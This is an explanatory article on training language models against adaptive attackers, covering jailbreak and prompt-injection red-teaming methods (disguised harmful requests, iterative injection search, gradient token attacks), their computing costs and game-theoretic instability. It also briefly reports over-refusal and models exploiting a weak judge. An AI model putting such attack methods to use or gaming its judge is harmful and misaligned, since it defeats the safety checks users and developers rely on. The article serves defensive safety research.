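# The limits of synchronous adversarial training for AI alignment: cost, unstable training and assumptions about access

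## What is synchronous adversarial training, and what is it meant to achieve?

Synchronous adversarial training is a way of making a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, harder to misuse. Developers train the model (the *defender*) against an *attacker*, a second model or a search procedure that produces inputs meant to make the defender misbehave. In each round of training, the defender responds to the attacker's inputs, and a *judge*, usually another language model or a classifier, scores the exchange. Both the attacker and the defender adapt based on these scores throughout the same training run.

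More commonly, a developer collects a list of prompts that the model ought to refuse, including known *jailbreaks* (prompts that get a model to do what its training taught it to refuse), and trains the model to turn them down. But people who attack the model later have no reason to stick to the list. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, measured the gap on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model that had already had standard safety training. They used the *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of test cases in which an attack produces the unwanted behaviour. On one benchmark, harmful requests in plain wording succeeded 2.7% of the time and reworded ones 30.3% of the time. On a second collection of disguised requests, the rate was 86.4%.

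Adding more attacks to the list helps only up to a point. When the same team trained a defender on stored attacks alone, it soon handled those attacks almost perfectly, but the skill carried over only partly to benchmarks it had not seen. Zheng, Guo and colleagues (2024) argue in *Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games* that each training cycle should target whatever the model currently gets wrong, and that nobody can list those failures in advance.

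### The objective

The mathematics comes from image recognition. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied classifiers that an attacker can fool by changing an image so slightly that a person would not notice. They wrote the training problem as

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

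In this formula, an image $x$ and its correct label $y$ come from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$. The attacker adds a change $\delta$ to the image, chosen from a set $\mathcal{S}$ of allowed changes. The loss $L$ grows as the classifier, whose weights are $\theta$, gets the label more badly wrong. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the allowed change that raises the loss most. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over images, and the outer minimum is the defender's problem of choosing weights that keep the average worst-case loss low.

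A solution with a small loss for every change in $\mathcal{S}$ guarantees that no attack in $\mathcal{S}$ can fool the classifier. The guarantee does not cover attacks outside $\mathcal{S}$.

How well adversarial training works also depends on what the attacker can see. *White-box access* means access to a model's weights, internal activations and gradients (a gradient gives the direction in which a small change raises the loss fastest). *Black-box access* means being able only to send a model inputs and see its outputs. The best network that Mądry and colleagues trained on handwritten digits kept more than 89% accuracy against their strongest attacks, which used gradients, and more than 95% against weaker attacks that didn't. On CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, the figures were 46% and 64%.

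Two parts of this setup, the set $\mathcal{S}$ and the attacker, are hard to apply to language. For images, $\mathcal{S}$ can be defined by a numerical limit on how much each pixel's value may change. Sentences have no comparable measure, and the relevant set is something like "every rewording that keeps the original intent". The attacker for images is a short calculation that starts afresh on each picture and follows the gradient in small steps. Small steps are awkward in text because it comes in whole words, so most recent methods train a second language model as the attacker.

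Zheng and colleagues call their version Game-theoretical Preference Optimization (GPO) and write it as

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\mu}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,r(x,y)\;-\;R_{\text{div}}(x)\Big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the defender and $\mu$ is the attacker, while $x$ now stands for a prompt that the attacker writes and $y$ for the defender's answer. The judge's safety score $r(x,y)$ is high when the answer is safe, so the defender maximises it and the attacker minimises it. These roles are reversed from before only because the objective now uses a score instead of a loss. The term $R_{\text{div}}$ rewards the attacker for prompts unlike its earlier ones. Without that reward, the attacker tends to find one pattern that works and repeat it, which teaches the defender little.

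### One round of training

For example, a harmless seed request might ask how to kill a frozen process on a Linux computer. The attacker receives it with an instruction to make it look alarming without changing its meaning. Linux processes have "parents" and "children", so the rewrite might ask how to kill a child that ignores every polite request to die, without disturbing the parent. The defender receives only the rewrite. It can explain the command, or it can mistake the request for a harmful one and refuse.

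The judge then checks whether the rewrite still asks for the same thing as the seed and whether the defender refused. The attacker wins here if the defender refused, because refusing harmless requests that resemble harmful ones (*over-refusal*) is itself a fault. The defender wins if it gives a helpful answer. With a harmful seed, the attacker instead disguises the request as something innocent and wins if the defender complies. Liu and colleagues use equal numbers of harmful and harmless seeds, because a defender that met only harmful ones could win every round by refusing everything.

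Both sides then need an update, but the score arrives only once the text is finished and doesn't show which words to change. *Policy-gradient* methods get round this by having the model produce several attempts, then making the better ones more probable and the worse ones less so (a "policy" is a model viewed as a rule for choosing what to do next). *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a study from Microsoft, uses a variant called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. Suppose the attacker writes four versions of the Linux question and only one draws a refusal. The scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. GRPO subtracts the mean from each score and divides by the standard deviation, which gives roughly +1.73 for the version that worked and −0.58 for each of the others. These numbers determine whether training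 makes each version's words more or less probable, and how strongly. If all four had drawn a refusal, every score would equal the mean and the attacker would learn nothing from that seed. The defender learns in the same way from its own answers, with the attack score reversed.

Left alone, a policy-gradient method will chase the score anywhere, including into text that no person would write. These methods therefore usually subtract a *KL penalty*. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and here it compares the model in training with a reference copy. For the defender, the quantity to maximise becomes, on average,

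$$r(x,y)\;-\;\beta\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference copy and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting away from it. The attacker has a penalty of the same form. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, point out that this keeps both models close to human-readable text. That gives it a job rather like that of $\mathcal{S}$ in the image case, since it limits what the attacker may try, though with a price instead of a wall. The choice of reference varies. Paulus and colleagues hold on to the original model throughout, whereas Zheng and colleagues compare each model with its own version from the round before, which slows the change in any one round without tying the model to its starting point.

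### Three schedules

Methods differ a good deal in when each side gets to adapt.

- **Fixed attack set.** The developer gathers attacks once and trains the defender on them. The attacker never adapts.
- **Staged rounds.** The developer trains an attacker, uses its prompts to train the defender, and then repeats the whole procedure, with each stage a separate job.
- **Both sides adapt in one run.** Attacker and defender keep meeting, and each learns from what the other has lately become.

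Paulus and colleagues describe staged rounds as the standard procedure but criticize them as inefficient and potentially unstable. Their own method updates both models on every batch of exchanges. *AgentSafeEvo* (2026), a method for agents (language models that carry out tasks), also computes both updates from the same set of interactions.

However, many methods that run as a single process still alternate between training the attacker and training the defender. Bullwinkel and colleagues freeze the defender while the attacker learns for a set number of steps, then swap. *MAGIC* (2026) also freezes one side while the other updates. *DACE* (2026) updates the attacker first, and mixes previously successful attacks into the defender's new batches so that the defender does not forget how to handle them. GPO trains the defender for 200 steps, then the attacker for 400. Turns this long make a single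 run hard to distinguish from staged rounds. The two differ in how long one side stays frozen while the other learns, and no obvious number of steps separates them.

The GPO results also give a first idea of the benefit of training against an attacker that changes during training. Zheng and colleagues compared GPO with ordinary reinforcement learning on a fixed set of prompts, and tested both on three collections of harmful prompts.

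| Test set | Fixed prompts (ASR) | GPO without diversity reward (ASR) | GPO with diversity reward (ASR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Red Teaming | 10.89% | 9.27% | 4.54% |
| PKU-BeaverTails | 8.28% | 7.81% | 3.44% |
| ToxicChat | 24.06% | 21.88% | 14.37% |

GPO beats the fixed prompts on all three. But the adaptive attacker alone accounted for only about half a point to two points of the improvement, and most of the gain came when the attacker also had an incentive to vary its prompts. An attacker that adapts by finding one good trick and repeating it seems not much better than a fixed list of prompts. The test prompts were also static and not adjusted to the defender under test, so the table cannot show how GPO fares against attacks tailored to it.

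In training infrastructure, "synchronous" has another meaning. It describes a setup where the machines that generate text wait for each weight update before generating more.

### What an equilibrium would give

The hope behind synchronous adversarial training comes from game theory. In a *zero-sum game*, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only its own. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose at random, with equal odds for each move.

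Liu and colleagues prove that if the attacker and defender reach a Nash equilibrium in their zero-sum game, the defender gives a safe answer to every possible prompt, including prompts that never came up in training. Suppose the judge scores a bare refusal as zero and a harmful answer below zero. The defender could always refuse everything, so at equilibrium it must average at least zero. If some prompt would still draw a harmful answer, the attacker could push the score below zero by switching to that prompt. But at equilibrium neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy, so no such prompt exists.

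This guarantee is much stronger than a list can provide. But it applies to the endpoint of training, an exact equilibrium that Liu and colleagues concede is hard to reach in practice. The theorem defines "safe" as anything the judge scores at zero or above, so harmful outputs that the judge misses also count as safe. The attacker in the proof can choose any prompt, while a real attacker model is limited to what its training has taught it to write.

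Paulus and colleagues dispute that the game should be zero-sum. If the attacker is rewarded for anything that is bad for the defender, it can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a proper refusal nor a useful answer. In their version, the attacker is rewarded only when the defender treats a harmful request as harmless or a harmless request as harmful. They still characterise a Nash equilibrium for this game, since the definition does not require the two sides' rewards to sum to zero.

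### Three claims against the method

The criticisms that need testing come from a survey. Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, review work that treats alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, as a game between players. They class a method as "synchronous interaction" when both sides act within the same round, and they sort such methods into two families:

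- **Attacker-defender** methods train a model against generated attacks, as GPO does.
- **Generator-evaluator** methods set a model that produces answers against one that assesses them (sometimes the same model in both roles), largely to reduce the need for human labels.

The survey's table lists eleven synchronous methods, some of which aim at better reasoning or truthfulness and have little to do with jailbreaks. The class also includes GPO, which alternates in long turns, although Paulus and colleagues present their work as a move away from alternation. The survey contrasts this class with "sequential interaction", where one player explicitly moves first. The boundary between the two looks loose, because in the attacker-defender games above the attacker has to write its prompt before the defender can answer, and *MAGIC* describes its own setup as a sequential game. It is probably best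 to treat "synchronous" as the name of a family and not take it too literally.

Cai and colleagues write that many methods in this family need a lot of computing, are sensitive to training dynamics, and rest on assumptions that realistic black-box settings rarely meet. They make this claim in a single sentence, without giving figures or saying which methods they mean. Each point is plausible but must be made more specific before evidence can count for or against it.

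Training two models obviously takes more computing than training one, so the claim that synchronous training needs too much computing should be tested against a defender trained on a fixed attack set to the same level of safety. The claim that training is unstable is true to the extent that modest changes, such as to the update rule, the judge or the age of the training data, greatly change the finished defender, or that the two models keep adapting to each other without settling.

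The claim about black-box settings is the hardest to interpret because the survey does not name the assumptions. It could mean that updating a defender requires access to its weights, which a company renting a model through an online service does not have. It could also mean that the attacker used in training may not represent the people who attack the model after release, who may have more access, more patience or very different methods. These are separate problems, since a developer with full access to its own model avoids the first but may still have a serious problem with the second.

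## Where does the computing cost come from, and how large is it?

Synchronous adversarial training takes a lot of computation mainly because it needs fresh attacks, answers and judgements before every update. A developer can generate a fixed attack set once and reuse it, but an adapting attacker has to generate new attacks for each update, since an attack that worked on an earlier version of the defender may not work on the current one.

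The cost of one update is roughly

$$C_{\text{update}}\;\approx\;B\,K\,(c_A+c_D+c_J)\;+\;\sum_{m} g_m$$

Here $B$ is the number of examples in a batch and $K$ is the number of attempts the attacker makes on each one. For a single attempt, $c_A$ is the compute needed to write the attack, $c_D$ the compute needed for the defender's answer and $c_J$ the compute needed to judge it. The last term sums $g_m$, the compute needed for a gradient step, over every model $m$ that the developer trains, which is one model if only the defender learns and two if the attacker also learns.

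As a rule of thumb, a model with $N$ parameters (adjustable weights) does about $2N$ arithmetic operations for each token (a word or piece of a word) it reads or writes. Learning from a token takes about $6N$ operations, so learning from an answer takes about three times as much arithmetic as writing it. If a method makes 240 attempts on each example and then learns from a single answer, the defender's writing alone takes about 80 times as much arithmetic as the learning.

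The arithmetic also understates how long it takes to generate text. During training, a GPU (the kind of processor that runs these models) can process all the tokens of a finished text at once, but a model usually has to generate new text one token at a time. Developers make up for some of this by generating many texts in parallel.

### Why text is harder to search than images

Following the gradient in small steps takes fairly little computation for images, because one forward and backward pass through the classifier gives a useful direction in which to change each pixel.

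The same approach fails for text. A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and an attacker with white-box access can compute a gradient for those numbers. But a small step away from the embedding of "dog" lands on a point that matches no word, and the nearest real token may be too far away for the gradient to be accurate. Programs that attack text with gradients therefore use them to draw up a shortlist of replacement tokens, then run the model on the candidates and keep what works. The open model Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so an attacker has about 2.6 million possible single-token changes to search in a 20-token string.

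According to *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026), even the fastest gradient attacks take about one minute on one GPU per example. The paper studies *prompt injection*, where an attacker hides instructions in data that a model reads, such as a web page or an email, to take over the model's behaviour.

One shortcut is to let the attacker adjust embeddings directly, without requiring them to match real words. Chen and colleagues tried this on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, giving the attacker ten adjustable embeddings in one of three positions and either five or ten gradient steps. All six set-ups did worse than ordinary training on simple fixed attacks, with attacks succeeding between 2.2% and 7.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% for the fixed-attack model. The lowest score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, was 25.9%, down from the original model's 46.5%.

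The loss of ability is a problem, but the security result is weaker evidence than it looks because the test used fixed attack templates, which the comparison model already resisted almost perfectly. When one adaptive method is used instead, 89% of attacks succeed against that model. Chen and colleagues do not report how the embedding-trained models perform against adaptive attacks, where adversarial training ought to help most.

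Developers who want attacks in readable language can train a model to write them, as Paulus and colleagues do, or repeatedly ask an existing model for attempts and keep the best, as Chen and colleagues do. Training an attacker adds a second gradient step but may need only a few attempts per example, while repeated searching avoids that step but needs a great many attempts.

### Training the attacker: AdvGame

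Paulus and colleagues call their method AdvGame. It trains an attacker and a defender of 7 or 8 billion parameters each, and every seed request goes through the same loop:

1. The attacker writes two versions of the request.
2. The judge checks that each version keeps the original meaning, which takes two calls.
3. The defender writes two answers to each version that passes, so up to four answers.
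4. The judge picks the better answer to each version, which takes up to two more calls.
5. The judge compares the better answers that the two versions drew and picks the stronger attack, which takes one call.

Both models then learn to prefer the winning texts over the losing ones. A full loop requires two attacks, four answers and five judge calls. If a version changes the meaning of the request, the defender doesn't answer it, so the loop is shorter.

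The judge is much larger than the models in training, with 32 billion parameters in the runs on Qwen models and 70 billion in the runs on Llama models. The rule of thumb above gives a rough idea of how this affects the compute required. The estimates below assume that all texts have the same length and that training updates every weight.

| Share of the arithmetic for one seed (estimate) | Qwen: 7B players, 32B judge | Llama: 8B players, 70B judge |
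|---|---|---|
| Writing attacks and answers | 13% | 9% |
| Judging | 49% | 65% |
| Gradient steps for both models | 38% | 27% |

The true shares will differ, because the judge has to process more text to compare two answers than to check one rewrite. Judging is still probably the largest share of the computation, and it is easy to overlook when the method is described as "training two models". A smaller judge would reduce the computation, but it is risky. When Paulus and colleagues tried a 7-billion-parameter judge, the training rewards went up, and they suspect that the models were exploiting the judge's weaknesses.

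Memory is a separate constraint. For each player, AdvGame keeps the copy in training, the original model as a reference for the KL penalty, and a slowly moving average that writes the text. The copy in training needs the most memory of the three, since common optimisers store several extra numbers for every weight they adjust. Both players together need up to six sets of weights, plus the judge. At the usual two bytes per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter judge takes up 140 gigabytes, about the entire memory of an H200, the Nvidia data-centre GPU that Paulus and colleagues used. They do not say which of their GPUs host the judge.

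Each run used 16 H200 GPUs, eight to generate text and eight for training. Runs stopped after 48 hours or 1,000 updates, whichever came first, so each used at most 768 GPU-hours (16 GPUs for 48 hours). With 32 seeds in a batch, 1,000 updates required up to 64,000 attacks, 128,000 answers and 160,000 judge calls.

Paulus and colleagues accept that joint training takes more computation than training a defender alone, and call the extra computation "intrinsic". They defend it by pointing out that the developer also gets a trained attacker for testing other models. With ten tries per request, the attacker succeeded against the original Qwen model on 55.6% of a standard set of harmful requests, a rate comparable to that of established attack methods. This is a fair argument for a developer who needs such a tool, but one who only wants a safer defender still has to run the full joint training.

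### Searching for attacks: SecPO

Chen and colleagues do not train the attacker. They pay to use two general-purpose models through an online service, one to write injections and one to judge the results. For each training example, they run eight parallel searches of 30 rounds each. The first round uses ready-made templates. In later rounds, the attacker is given its recent attempts, the defender's responses and the judge's comments to try to improve its injections. The defender then trains on the highest-scoring of the 240 injections.

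The training set has 19,157 examples, so the defender has to respond to about 4.6 million injections. With a batch size of 256, the whole run has only about 75 updates, each based on more than 61,000 injections. Training the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 took 18 hours on 16 H200s, or 288 GPU-hours. On average, the defender responded to about 71 injections a second.

Keeping the attacks up to date means that the method spends a good deal of time waiting. Within a round, the attacker, the defender and the judge take turns, and in the published algorithm the update comes only after all 30 rounds. Eight of the 16 GPUs only run the defender for the search. The other eight handle training and presumably sit idle for much of the roughly 14 minutes that an average update takes.

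Running one gradient attack on each of the 19,157 examples would take about 319 GPU-hours, at one GPU-minute per attack. The eight GPUs that serve the search account for 144 GPU-hours, or about 27 seconds of GPU time per example for all 240 attempts. On the developer's own hardware, one gradient attack per example would therefore take roughly twice as much GPU time as the entire search. Still, 319 GPU-hours is feasible for a group that has just used 288. A better reason to avoid gradient attacks may be that they tend to produce gibberish, which Chen and colleagues expect a simple filter to catch.

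The comparison also understates how much computing the search needs, because most of it runs on other people's computers. The run needs about 9 million calls to outside models, including the rented attacker, the judge and nine final checks on each selected injection. Chen and colleagues do not report what these calls cost.

Their testing costs allow a rough estimate for the training run. Attacking 80 test cases 800 times each costs them under $200 with cheap models, or at most a third of a cent per attempt. At that price, the training run's 4.6 million attempts would cost about $14,000. This estimate could easily be several times too high or too low, because the training run used different models and shorter attempts. But if an H200 rents for around $3 an hour, the 288 GPU-hours cost less than $900, so the rented attacker and judge could well be by far the larger expense.

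The cost also depends on which attacker model the developer rents. In another test, Chen and colleagues used a much more expensive model that reasons at length before each attempt. The successful attacks on their best-defended model cost $34.90 on average and took 227 attempts, or about 15 cents per attempt. At that rate, a training run would cost roughly $700,000.

### Comparing the two runs

| | AdvGame | SecPO |
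|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Resisting jailbreaks | Resisting prompt injection |
| Defender | 7 or 8 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
| Models trained | Attacker and defender | Defender only |
| Attacks per example | 2 | 240 |
| Updates | Up to 1,000 | About 75 |
| Defender answers | Up to 128,000 | About 4.6 million |
| GPU-hours (H200) | Up to 768 | 288 |
| Rented models | None reported | Attacker and judge |

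The GPU-hours are not enough to conclude that SecPO uses less compute than AdvGame. AdvGame's 768 GPU-hours is an upper limit, and some runs may have finished well below it. SecPO's 288 excludes the attacker and the judge, and judging is probably the largest part of AdvGame's computation. The two methods also protect against different things, so neither could simply replace the other.

The most striking difference is in the number of attempts: SecPO uses at least 36 times as many defender answers as AdvGame. One likely reason is that SecPO's search starts afresh on every example, so information about the defender's weaknesses from one example is lost on the next. A trained attacker retains what it has learned from seed to seed, but this approach requires more updates and a second model to train.

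*The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play, that reduces a different part of the computing cost. It freezes one base model and gives the attacker and the defender separate *LoRA adapters*, which are small sets of trainable weights added to a frozen model. Full training would adjust all of the roughly 16.8 million numbers in a 4,096 by 4,096 table of weights. An adapter of rank 64 (the size that Chen and colleagues use) instead adjusts two thin tables with about 0.5 million numbers between them. Both players can share the frozen base, which saves a great deal of memory.

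La Malfa and colleagues report up to 100 times greater "parameter efficiency" than full fine-tuning, on models of up to 14 billion parameters. This figure measures the reduction in how many weights training adjusts, and computing falls by far less. Training still requires the attacker to write, the defender to answer and the judge to read. The gradient step also has to pass through the frozen layers, so an adapter saves only about a third of that step's arithmetic, which would be about 13% of the total in the Qwen estimate for AdvGame. The memory savings matter more, because they can determine whether a run fits on the available GPUs.

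SecPO allows a rough comparison between synchronous training and training on a fixed attack set. Chen and colleagues also trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on the attacks they had stored from the Llama run, which took 7 hours on eight H200s, or 56 GPU-hours. If GPU-hours are proportional to model size, an 8-billion-parameter model would need about 17 GPU-hours. By that estimate, the live search takes roughly 17 times as many GPU-hours as training on stored attacks, not counting the rented models.

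However, training that uses less computing does not always make a model as safe. Chen and colleagues held the training objective constant and found that 89% of attacks from one adaptive method succeeded against the Llama model trained on simple fixed attacks, compared with 29% against the model trained with live search. Training on stored copies of the strong attacks is a more serious alternative to live search, but someone still has to run the search that produces them.

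The GPU-hours for a single run also leave out the computation used to develop the method. Paulus and colleagues mention extensive tuning of the training settings, and their results cover 14 versions of AdvGame across the two model families. At the ceiling of 768 GPU-hours each, those 14 runs alone would take nearly 11,000 GPU-hours. Chen and colleagues say they did not systematically check how sensitive their method is to its settings because testing against adaptive attacks takes so much computation. Heavy computation and sensitivity to settings compound each other, because finding good settings takes many runs and each run takes many GPU-hours.

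### Larger models and longer searches

Every term in the formula that involves the defender grows roughly in proportion to the defender's size. Moving SecPO from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters would therefore raise training time from 288 GPU-hours to about 2,500, or nearly a week on the same 16 GPUs if the model and its training data fit in memory. This is an extrapolation, because neither study measures how computing cost or robustness changes as the defender grows. Chen and colleagues ran the live search only on the 8-billion-parameter model, and AdvGame's two defenders are almost the same size.

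The attacker and the judge need not grow at the same rate as the defender. In SecPO, both are rented, and a call to either costs the same whatever the defender's size. But a more capable defender may need a more capable attacker to expose its faults, and that could raise costs quickly, given the difference between a third of a cent and 15 cents per attempt.

The computation needed also rises in proportion to the number of attempts, and there is some evidence that later attempts bring diminishing returns. Chen and colleagues found that after about the 30th update to the defender, the search rarely found an injection that worked. The run had about 75 updates with the same search budget throughout, so around 60% of the attempts, some 2.7 million, came after that point. Those attempts may not have been wasted, since the defender still learned from the best injection in each search, whether or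 not it succeeded. But reducing the search budget as training progresses could probably achieve much the same result with less computation. A shorter search might miss the rare attacks that still work late in training, which are the ones most worth finding at that stage.

In the embedding experiments, increasing the search from five gradient steps to ten did lower the attack success rate for all three positions, for example from 7.0% to 4.4% when the adjustable embeddings sat at random points in the injection. It also lowered the MMLU-Pro score every time, in that case from 45.3% to 40.4%. A stronger attacker in training can therefore make the model less capable, a loss that GPU-hours don't measure. The text search caused no noticeable loss of this kind.

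Longer tasks may increase the computation needed more than larger models do. Chen and colleagues trained on short exercises in which the defender reads one input and writes one response. When they tested agents, each attempt meant running a complete task, often with several responses and calls to outside tools. If an average task took ten responses, a search of the same size would need 46 million responses. Chen and colleagues avoided this extra computation because, in their tests, the protection learned from short exercises carried over to agent tasks. Developers would need much more computation if it didn't carry over to their own agents.

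### Who can afford it?

Chen and colleagues searched for attacks partly because they think the alternative, training an attacker by reinforcement learning alongside the defender, is too expensive. They call it "almost infeasible outside frontier industry labs" and cite *MAGIC* in support, but give no figure.

This claim looks too strong for models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. AdvGame does exactly what Chen and colleagues describe, and it ran on 16 H200s, the same number and type of GPU that they used. It took at most about 2.7 times their GPU-hours, and they had large extra costs for rented models. Most of the AdvGame team worked at Meta, so their run alone does not show that a university could manage it. But La Malfa and colleagues, who work at King's College London, Oxford and Sussex, trained attackers and defenders together on models of up to 14 billion parameters, using adapters to keep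 the cost down.

Self-RedTeam, the method of Liu and colleagues, uses one model in both roles, so there is only one set of weights to train. Liu and colleagues released their code, and Paulus and colleagues used it to train their own Llama version as a baseline. This is further evidence that teams other than a method's inventors can run it, although Paulus's team was again largely at Meta.

The claim is more plausible for models of the size that companies deploy. A defender with 800 billion parameters, a hundred times the size of the Llama model, would need about 28,800 GPU-hours for a run like SecPO's, assuming that GPU-hours grow in proportion to model size. That would occupy 1,200 H200s for a day. Few universities have that many, but a frontier laboratory could probably spare them. Models that use only part of their weights for each token would need fewer GPU-hours. Nobody outside those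 companies can check the estimate against a real run because, as Chen and colleagues note, the production-scale recipes for adversarial training against prompt injection remain proprietary.

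## Why might an attacker and a defender trained together never settle?

A longer run is worth the extra computation only if training is making progress. It usually is for a model that learns from a fixed set of examples, because the loss function doesn't change and each small step downhill brings the model closer to a minimum. In a minimal example, the model is a single number $x$ and the loss is $x^2/2$, which is lowest at zero. The slope at any point is $x$, so with a step size of 0.1 each update removes a tenth of $x$. A model that starts at 1 gets to within 0.00003 of the minimum in 100 updates.

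In synchronous adversarial training, each side's loss depends on what the other side does. An update that helps the defender against the current attacker also changes which attacks work best, and the attacker's next update changes what the defender should do. Each side can improve against the other at every step without the pair getting closer to an equilibrium.

### A game with two numbers

The standard illustration has one number per player. Let $x$ measure how much too willing the defender is to comply, with negative values for a defender that refuses too much. Let $y$ measure how far the attacker favours disguised harmful requests over harmless requests that look alarming. The defender's loss, which is also the attacker's gain, is

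$$f(x,y)=xy$$

The attacker can beat an over-compliant defender with disguised harmful requests and an over-cautious one with harmless requests that look alarming. The only Nash equilibrium is at (0,0), where the defender is neither over-compliant nor over-cautious and the attacker favors neither kind of request. *Two steps at a time* (2020), a paper on generative adversarial networks (GANs), calls this game the canonical example of cycling. GANs pair a network that produces fake images with one that tries to tell them from real ones, and much of the theory of adversarial training comes from attempts to train them stably.

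The defender moves down the slope of $f$ and the attacker moves up it. If both update at the same moment with a step size of 0.1, the rule is

$$x_{t+1}=x_t-0.1\,y_t,\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t+0.1\,x_t$$

The defender starts over-compliant and the attacker neutral, at (1, 0). The first three updates move them to (1, 0.1), (0.99, 0.2) and (0.97, 0.299), as the attacker learns to send disguised harmful requests and the defender slowly becomes more careful. After about 16 updates the defender is neutral, but the attacker now leans so heavily towards harmful requests that the defender goes on to over-refuse. The attacker then swings towards harmless requests, and the defender follows. After about 63 updates the defender is over-compliant and the attacker neutral again, but the defender's fault has grown from 1 to 1.37.

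The outward drift follows from multiplying out the new squared distance from the equilibrium:

$$(x-0.1y)^2+(y+0.1x)^2=1.01\,(x^2+y^2)$$

Each update therefore multiplies the distance by $\sqrt{1.01}$, so after 100 updates it is about 1.64. Smaller steps slow the drift but don't reverse it. With a step size of 0.01 and 1,000 updates, the players travel about as far round the circle and end at a distance of 1.05. *Training GANs with Centripetal Acceleration* (2019) traces the cycling to a conservation law like the one that keeps a frictionless pendulum swinging. *Optimistic mirror descent in saddle-point problems* (2018) finds that the outward spiral can occur even when the step size shrinks towards zero during training.

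In many of the methods described earlier, the attacker and defender take turns updating, so the attacker reacts to the defender's new position instead of its old one. In the example, this means replacing $x_t$ with $x_{t+1}$ in the attacker's update. The quantity $x^2+y^2-0.1xy$ then stays constant, so the players follow a nearly circular ellipse, always between 0.98 and 1.03 from the equilibrium. They no longer drift outwards, but they never reach it. This fits a remark in *Extragradient with player sampling for faster Nash equilibrium finding* (2019) that alternating updates do better than simultaneous ones in one common type of GAN.

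The benefit of taking turns depends on how long the turns are. If each player makes ten updates while the other stays frozen, the effective step size is 1, and the pair returns exactly to its starting point every six rounds. With 20 or more updates per turn, the players move further and further out. This example is a reason to be wary of long turns, although GPO's turns of 200 and 400 steps are not directly comparable, because a language model eventually runs out of ways to improve against a frozen opponent, whereas $x$ can keep falling without limit.

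### Slowing the chase down

A penalty that pulls each player towards a fixed point works like friction. As a stand-in for the KL penalty, add $0.05x^2$ to the defender's loss and subtract $0.05y^2$ from the attacker's gain, which pulls both towards zero with strength 0.1. Simultaneous updates become

$$x_{t+1}=0.99\,x_t-0.1\,y_t,\qquad y_{t+1}=0.99\,y_t+0.1\,x_t$$

Each update now multiplies the squared distance by $0.99^2+0.1^2=0.9901$, so after 100 updates the distance is about 0.61. But the penalty has to be strong enough for the step size. At the same strength, any step size above about 0.2 sends the players outwards again.

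Another remedy is the *extragradient* step, in which both players look ahead before they move. As *A method for escaping limit cycles in training GANs* (2020) sets it out, each player takes a provisional step, measures the slope at the place where both have landed, then goes back and makes the real update using that slope:

$$\tilde x=x_t-0.1\,y_t,\quad \tilde y=y_t+0.1\,x_t;\qquad x_{t+1}=x_t-0.1\,\tilde y,\quad y_{t+1}=y_t+0.1\,\tilde x$$

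Substituting the first pair into the second gives exactly the same updates as the penalty did.

| Update rule | Distance after 100 updates | Slope measurements per player |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 1.64 | 100 |
| Alternating | 1.02 | 100 |
| Simultaneous, with penalty | 0.61 | 100 |
| Extragradient | 0.61 | 200 |

The tie arises partly because the step size and the penalty are set to the same number, and it makes the penalty look better than it would in practice. In the example the penalty pulls towards the equilibrium, but a real KL penalty pulls towards a reference model, which has the faults that training is meant to remove. If the reference is the starting point (1,0), the players settle about 0.1 away from the true equilibrium. With a penalty ten times as strong, they settle 0.71 away. A developer who raises the penalty to stabilise training therefore also keeps the defender closer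 to its old behaviour.

The extragradient step has no such bias, but it needs two slope measurements per update. For a language model, that could nearly double the computation per update. With only 100 measurements, the extragradient step reaches 0.78.

Noise is another problem. The example uses exact slopes, but real training estimates them from a small batch of texts. *Reducing Noise in GAN Training with Variance Reduced Extragradient* (2019) gives an example where noise makes the extragradient method fail. *Explore Aggressively, Update Conservatively* (2020) proposes different sizes for the provisional step and the real one, and proves that this version converges despite noise in games like $xy$.

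### The average model and the last model

The convergence proofs for language models mostly concern a simpler game than attacker against defender. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) defines a game in which both players have the same task, answering a given prompt, so one model can play both sides. A preference model estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person would prefer one answer to the other. At the equilibrium, a model's answers win at least half the time, on average, against those of any other model. The equilibrium may be a random mixture of answers, because a population can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

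Convergence proofs for such games establish one of two results. *Average-iterate convergence* means that the average of all the policies seen during training approaches the equilibrium, while *last-iterate convergence* means that the final policy does. In the simultaneous $xy$ run, for example, the average of the first 100 positions is only 0.26 from the equilibrium, because points on opposite sides of the equilibrium cancel out, but the last position is 1.64 away. If the spiral keeps growing, even the average eventually ends up far from the equilibrium, at a distance of about 1.4 after 1,000 updates. Proofs of average-iterate convergence therefore require bounded strategies, such as probabilities, and suitable step sizes.

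For a language model, using the average would mean keeping every copy from training and picking one at random for each reply. A thousand copies of an 8-billion-parameter model take up about 16 terabytes. Munos and colleagues give memory as a reason to want convergence of the last policy, which is normally the one that developers release. (Averaging the copies' weights into a single model is much cheaper, but it is not the same as mixing their answers.)

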